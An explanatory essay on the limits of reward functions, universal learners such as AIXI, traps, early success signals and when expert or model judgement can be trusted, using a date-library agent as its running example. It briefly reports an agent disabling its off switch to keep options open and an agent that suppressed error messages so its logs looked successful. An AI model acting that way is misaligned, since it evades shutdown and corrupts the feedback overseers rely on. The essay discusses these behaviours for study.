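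### Can one number express every goal?

According to Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis*, we can think of any goal as maximising the expected total of a single numerical reward. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) added a second hypothesis, that maximising reward in a rich environment is enough to produce most or all of the abilities we call intelligence. For example, a squirrel that only minimises its hunger still has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead its rivals. The Go program AlphaZero got +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing before the end of the game, yet it found new openings and learned to play safe when ahead. The same method then worked for chess and shogi.

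AlphaZero shows that designers don't have to specify each ability separately. But Silver and colleagues expect many different rewards to produce similar abilities, and if they are right, abilities are poor evidence of what an agent is trying to achieve. An agent needs to read code well whether it repairs the library's faults or hides them. Silver and colleagues also accept that an agent with a very long stream of experience can't learn without intermediate feedback, so they don't claim a reward years later would be enough.

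*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proved that there are tasks that no Markov reward can express. A Markov reward can depend on the current situation, the action and the next situation, but not on anything earlier. One such task has two situations and two actions, and the agent has to use each action in exactly one situation.

Suppose the date library runs on a main server and a backup, and the agent installs either Linux or Windows on each. The maintainers want a different system on each server, so that one fault can't bring down both, but they don't mind which server gets which. When the agent sets up a server, it sees only whether that server is the main one or the backup. Let x and y be the rewards for Linux and Windows on the main server, and let u and v be the corresponding rewards on the backup.

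| Main server | Backup | Acceptable? | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | Linux | No | x + u |
| Linux | Windows | Yes | x + v |
| Windows | Linux | Yes | y + u |
| Windows | Windows | No | y + v |

The two acceptable totals add up to x + y + u + v, as do the two unacceptable ones. So whatever numbers the designer picks, the acceptable arrangements can't both score higher than the unacceptable ones.

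The usual reply is to enlarge the state so that the agent and the reward can take more into account. If the agent can see which system it put on the main server, the designer can give it a point for choosing the other system for the backup. The same change works for Abel and colleagues' second example, in which an agent has to keep moving in the same direction across a grid. No reward based only on position can express this task, but one that also depends on the agent's last direction can.

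A larger state also lets the designer account for harms that don't simply add up. Suppose the library's support staff can cope with one failure a month but not with ten, and the harm from n failures is n². A fixed penalty per failure can't match this. If the state includes the number of failures so far, the designer can set the penalty for the nth failure at 2n − 1. The penalties for three failures then total 1 + 3 + 5 = 9 points, which is 3².

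In these examples, the agent has to remember only one earlier choice or a running count. In the worst case, the right reward depends on the whole history, and 200 decisions with two options each allow about 10⁶⁰ possible histories. Abel and colleagues doubt that agents could learn from such rewards because the number of histories grows so quickly with their length.

They also checked how common the problem is by drawing random sets of acceptable action rules in small environments, mostly with four situations and three actions. Under nearly all the conditions they tried, Markov rewards couldn't express some of the sets, and failures became more common as the acceptable rules became less alike. Their algorithm finds a suitable reward whenever one exists, but it needs a full description of the environment. A task that can be expressed in each of two environments may also have no single reward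 that works in both.

A designer who wants an agent to follow a particular rule can always write a suitable reward. In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022), this reward is +1 for the action the rule would take and −1 for any other. But to write it, the designer must already know the right action in every situation, which leaves the agent nothing to discover.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) works out which preferences fit Sutton's hypothesis, without confirming or rejecting it. The preferences must satisfy John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's four conditions for expected utility, and a fifth about preferences over time. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that these conditions exclude people who can't rank two goals against each other, and people who won't trade one goal for any amount of another.

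For example, the maintainers might refuse any risk of leaking a password in return for a faster library. If a faster patch earns 1 point and a leak loses 1,000,000, the agent will merge a faster patch that has a one in ten million chance of causing a leak, because the expected total is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. A larger penalty only lowers the risk that the agent will accept. The designer could forbid such patches outright, but that rule would be a constraint on the agent, not part of the reward.

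Being able to state a goal also doesn't mean you can measure it. "Minus one for every user failure within six months" describes what the library's maintainers want quite well, but nobody can calculate it before the six months have passed.

### Can one guarantee cover every learner?

In 1996, David Wolpert proved a *no-free-lunch theorem*, which states that no learning method is better than any other when averaged over all possible problems. For example, suppose ten patches can each be sound or faulty, and all 1,024 patterns are equally probable. After the learner has seen nine results, the tenth patch is still equally likely to be sound or faulty. Any prediction therefore has a 50 per cent chance of being right, whether the learner expects the tenth patch to resemble the first nine or to differ from them. In 1997, Wolpert and William Macready proved a similar result for search, where all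 methods that never try the same option twice do equally well on average, including picking options at random.

The common reply is that real problems aren't drawn uniformly from all possible problems. With 1,000 patches, fewer than one pattern in a million could be written as a program more than 2 per cent shorter than the pattern, because there are too few short programs. A uniform draw therefore almost always gives a world without useful regularities. Real faults, however, cluster in complicated modules and follow hurried changes, so a learner biased towards these regularities can beat chance.

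The reply is right, but the learner still needs assumptions that match its world. One ambitious response is to consider every world a computer program could produce and give simpler ones more weight. In Ray Solomonoff's version, a world whose shortest program is k bits long gets a weight of about 2⁻ᵏ. Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI uses such weights as its *prior*, its beliefs before seeing any evidence, and picks the actions with the highest expected return. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter argued that AIXI could learn any learnable task, probably better than any other unbiased agent. He called it a mathematical "solution" of the AI problem, though no computer could run it exactly.

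The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language (formally, the universal Turing machine). This hardly matters for prediction, because translating between languages adds at most a fixed number of bits, and so at most a fixed number of extra mistakes on a predictable sequence. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that no such result holds for AIXI. Unlike a predictor, which sees the right answer whatever it forecasts, an agent sees only the results of its own actions, so a false belief about an action it never takes can last forever.

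They constructed what they call a *dogmatic prior*, which can be built around any action rule that a computer can follow, such as always using the worse of the library's two checks. The prior gives a large weight to a world that behaves normally as long as the agent follows this rule but gives zero reward forever after the first departure. It leaves a small weight for ordinary worlds.

With average rewards between 0 and 1, let the two weights be in the ratio 1 to ε. The agent then values any departure from the rule at no more than

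ε/(1 + ε)

With ε = 0.01, that is just under 0.01. The worse check earns 0.8 on average, because 80 per cent of the patches that pass it cause no failure. The agent therefore keeps using it, although the better check would earn 0.9. A single trial of the better check would refute the belief, but the agent never runs one. Its observations fit both kinds of world equally well, so the weights don't change.

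The difficulty remains even if we call such a prior contrived. With ε = 0.01, Leike and Hutter's construction needs at most seven extra bits to run an ordinary program in the dogmatic language. Translating the other way doesn't take much more if the dogma is simple. We could require the language to be close to some natural reference language, but somebody would still have to choose the reference.

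The same problem affects a proposed general test of intelligence. Shane Legg and Hutter defined an agent's intelligence as its average return over all computable worlds, weighted by simplicity. Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI can score close to the minimum on this test if someone else chooses the language used to measure simplicity, and that an agent that does nothing can score close to the maximum. Other standards for a universal learner have problems too.

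| Proposed standard | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| The best possible return in the actual world | The agent has to know beforehand which world it is in |
| No other rule does at least as well in every world and better in some (*Pareto optimality*) | Every rule meets this standard |
| The highest average return, weighted by simplicity | The ranking depends on the language |
| In every world, choices that eventually become as good as possible and stay so | No agent can achieve this |
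| In every world, an average shortfall that shrinks to zero over time | Achievable, but it can require disastrous experiments |

Every rule is Pareto optimal because no different rule does at least as well in every computable world. Two different rules must choose different actions in some situation, and some computable world gives full reward forever to an agent that follows the first rule there and nothing to one that follows the second. In another computable world, the rewards are reversed.

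More exploration helps with a dogmatic prior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that methods such as Thompson sampling, which Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues used for podcasts, can alleviate AIXI's failure to converge. But the last standard in the table compares an agent with the best it could do from its present situation. An agent that has destroyed everything of value meets that standard, because nothing it could do now would be better.

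### Why traps rule out a guarantee

Suppose the library has to convert its only copy of some records tonight, and the agent can use program A or program B. One of them will permanently destroy the records. It is A in world 1 and B in world 2, and everything the agent has observed is the same in both worlds.

Any action rule picks A with some probability p and B with probability 1 − p. Then

chance of ruin in world 1 = p

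chance of ruin in world 2 = 1 − p

The chances of ruin in the two worlds add up to 1, so at least one of them is 50 per cent or more. Tossing a coin makes the chance exactly 50 per cent in both worlds, and always choosing the same program makes ruin certain in one of them. The proof covers every value of p, so no rule can bring both chances below 50 per cent.

The damage also lasts. If ruin lowers reward by one point a day, the expected regret after T days is at least T/2 in one of the worlds. With the best bandit methods, regret grows only with the square root of T, which is possible because a bad choice in a bandit problem never worsens the options available later.

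With a backup, the agent could try either program and restore the records if the program failed. A clue that points to the safe program 90 per cent of the time in both worlds would reduce the chance of ruin to 10 per cent. Both remedies depend on facts about the task that a general learning method can't supply by itself. Leike and Hutter mention a positive result that also depends on such facts. An agent like AIXI approaches the best possible behaviour if it looks further and further ahead and its world belongs to a known class in which no mistake is permanent.

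### Can one sign show success early?

No early sign of success can be right in every case, though an imperfect one would still be useful. Suppose all the library's users live in one country, and its parliament votes in February on whether to abolish the clock change. If parliament abolishes it, the December patch never harms anyone; otherwise, the patch breaks users' servers in March. The maintainers can observe only the same facts in December either way, so any test they run then must give the same verdict in both cases and be wrong in one. An early sign can therefore show only that success is more or less likely.

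**Resources** often indicate success because they are useful for many purposes. A chess player who is a rook ahead usually wins. But success may require spending resources. A player may give up her queen to force checkmate, and a rocket may nearly empty its main tanks to reach orbit. Resources can also accumulate because of failure, as when a hospital ends the year with a large surplus because it turned patients away.

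**Options kept open** can be measured formally as *empowerment*, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed in 2005. Empowerment is the largest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry to its later observations. In a predictable world, this is the logarithm of the number of different situations the agent can reach in a given number of steps. A robot that can reach 16 places has log₂ 16 = 4 bits of empowerment, and one that can reach only one place has 0 bits. A low value can therefore indicate a trap. Empowerment works poorly when a task requires commitment. For example, maintainers who never release a new version keep all their options open but don't help their users.

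Many harmful plans also benefit from keeping options open. For example, an agent that disables its off switch gains options whether its aims are good or bad. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, in environments with certain symmetries, keeping options open is optimal for most reward functions.

Turner and colleagues had earlier proposed *attainable utility preservation*, which penalises an agent for changing how well it could achieve a set of other goals, compared with doing nothing. Suppose the other goals are building the next release and restoring yesterday's data. If the agent deletes the backup, its chance of building the release stays the same and its chance of restoring the data drops from 0.9 to 0, so the average change is 0.45. Gains are penalised as well as losses, which discourages an agent from acquiring power it doesn't need. But an agent that does nothing gets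 no penalty, and the December patch would probably result in almost none, because it harms users without changing what the agent can do.

**Calibrated forecasts** give probabilities that match how often events happen, so about 80 per cent of the events given an 80 per cent chance happen. Suppose 20 of every 100 patches are faulty. One forecaster gives every patch a 20 per cent chance of being faulty. Another gives 80 patches a 5 per cent chance, and four of them are faulty. It gives the other 20 an 80 per cent chance, and 16 of them are faulty. Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, but only the second helps the maintainers decide which patches to hold back. The Brier score, where lower is better, reflects this difference (0.16 for the first and 0.07 for the second).

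An accurate forecaster can also cause the harm he predicts. Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, retell the story of a New York doctor in the early twentieth century who was famous for spotting typhoid before other symptoms appeared. He felt each patient's tongue before making his forecast and carried the disease from patient to patient on his hands, so his forecasts always came true.

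Consistency can improve judgement. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes an experiment in which 29 clinicians used personality tests to decide whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Lewis Goldberg, who ran it, built a statistical model of how each clinician weighed the test scores. On new cases, the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on. A model contains no more information about what the scores mean than its clinician has, but it applies the same weights every time.

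But a judge can be consistently wrong. The agent with the dogmatic prior follows its beliefs perfectly and uses the worse check forever. Kahneman and Klein also warn that people tend to feel confident when their information is consistent, even if it is weak and redundant. Ten reviewers who rely on the same mistaken page of documentation will agree with one another.

Expert approval can be excellent evidence in one task and poor evidence in another. Researchers found that experienced nurses in neonatal intensive care could recognise life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, using some cues that weren't yet in the medical literature. But when Daniel Kahneman watched and interviewed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, he felt that he knew each one and could tell how they would perform, and results from the training school showed that the assessments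 had almost no predictive value.

### When expert judgement deserves trust

Kahneman had long documented errors of judgement, and Gary Klein had studied the skill of firefighters and other professionals. They expected to disagree about expertise, but concluded that intuition becomes reliable under two conditions. The environment must contain cues with a stable relation to what happens next, and the person must have a chance to learn those cues through long practice with rapid, unambiguous feedback.

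Fires and infections usually give such cues, but there are hardly any for the future price of a single share. Philip Tetlock found that experts' long-term political forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. The first condition can hold even when chance plays a part. A good poker player loses many hands, but she can learn to use the information in the cards and bets.

Professionals can meet the conditions in one part of their work and not in another. Auditors, for instance, may judge accounts receivable well and signs of fraud badly. Professionals cannot rely on their confidence to tell the difference, because a wrong intuition can feel just like a right one. Kahneman and Klein therefore advise looking at the environment and the expert's opportunities to learn.

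Robin Hogarth called an environment *kind* if its feedback is plentiful and accurate, and *wicked* if feedback is missing or misleading. Hogarth and colleagues later defined a kind environment as one where the cases a person learns from match the cases where the lesson will be used, apart from chance differences. They described four kinds of mismatch, using the example of a manager who hires people based on a test. The next table applies these four kinds to the date library.

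| Mismatch | The manager | The library's agent |
|---|---|---|
| The records leave out some cases | Low scorers never got the job, so nobody knows how they would have done | Nobody knows how rejected patches would have performed |
| Some recorded cases no longer occur | The best candidates have stopped applying | The most careful contributors have left |
| Special treatment changed the results | High scorers got excellent mentors | Patches the agent rated highly got an extra review |
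| The records have nothing relevant in common with the new cases | The manager judges candidates by their looks | The agent judges patches by their formatting |

A larger sample doesn't correct these mismatches, because they are systematic.

### What carries over to trained models

Kahneman and Klein wrote mainly about people, so applying their conditions to trained models takes some care. Models also need regular cues, because no learner can find a relation that doesn't exist. But a model may be able to learn from much weaker cues than a person can. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared human judgement with mechanical prediction. The mechanical method did better in 63 studies, about as well in 65 and worse in eight. Its advantage comes from detecting weak regularities and applying them consistently.

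Rapid feedback matters less for a model than for a person. A doctor may have forgotten the details of a case by the time its outcome arrives, but a training system can store the whole trajectory and attach the outcome later, as FutureWorld does. A model still needs feedback to be as accurate as a person does. If the log is empty both when a conversion was skipped and when it failed, a model can't learn from the log which of the two happened, however often it trains on it.

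Models can also practise far more than people. Chess masters need an estimated 10,000 hours of practice, while a program can play millions of games against itself. Practice games in chess follow exactly the same rules as real ones, but a simulator of the date library that leaves out clock changes behaves differently from the real library.

Trained agents also need a condition that Kahneman and Klein didn't list, which is that the agent shouldn't be able to improve its feedback without improving the outcome. The typhoid doctor corrupted his feedback by accident, but training can favour behaviour that does this. The agent that learned to suppress error messages began training in a kind environment with informative logs, but optimisation made the environment wicked because suppressing the messages made the logs misleading.

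Uneven expertise is a problem for models too. In Anthropic's 2025 study, a model's good behaviour in chat did not reliably predict how it behaved on agentic tasks.

Kahneman and Klein also say that an organisation can replace human judgement with an algorithm if it has an adequate list of variables, a reliable and measurable criterion, a body of similar cases, benefits that justify the cost, and a low chance that changing conditions will make the algorithm obsolete. Even then, people should keep monitoring the algorithm's performance. In its first winter, the date library has no cases that cover a spring, and its criterion is unreliable because some users never report their failures.

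### Should criteria be universal or local?

Universalists can accept all the impossibility proofs and reply that the proofs also cover worlds very unlike ours. Real tasks share the same physics, kinds of computers and human habits, so assumptions learned from one task can help with many others. Pretraining gives some support to this view. A language model that had learned to predict text from many fields became noticeably better at mathematics after further training that adjusted only 13 numbers. Universalists can also argue that local criteria sometimes conflict. When a patch passes the tests but the reviewer rejects it, the maintainers need some broader standard to decide between the two.

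Sceptics can reply that the evidence for general methods comes from a biased sample. Go has exact rules and mathematics problems have answers that a program can check, so researchers could see when training worked. On tasks where nobody can measure the outcome, a general method could fail without anyone recording it. This is the survivorship bias that Hogarth and colleagues describe, because results are missing for the cases in doubt. Sceptics can also appeal to Goodhart's law, because a sign of success that was reliable for a long time may fail once developers train on it.

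Defenders of local criteria don't need to settle that argument, because a local criterion can be useful without a general theory as long as people know the range in which it works. Maintainers can check the criterion against a long experiment and then use it for similar patches, but they may not notice when a patch falls outside that range. Kahneman and Klein give the example of firefighters whose experience of ordinary fires no longer applied in a skyscraper with unexpected damage to its heat shielding.

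The local view fits the evidence best, though it still relies on some general questions. For any task, one can ask whether early cues have predicted the outcome, whether the feedback showed what really happened, whether the new cases resemble the old ones, and whether a mistake can be undone. The answers have to come from the task. For the date library, running a server through both clock changes is a good test. A payroll library would need the same test if it calculates night shifts. It would also need a test for the start of the tax year, and nothing in the date library's records would show that.
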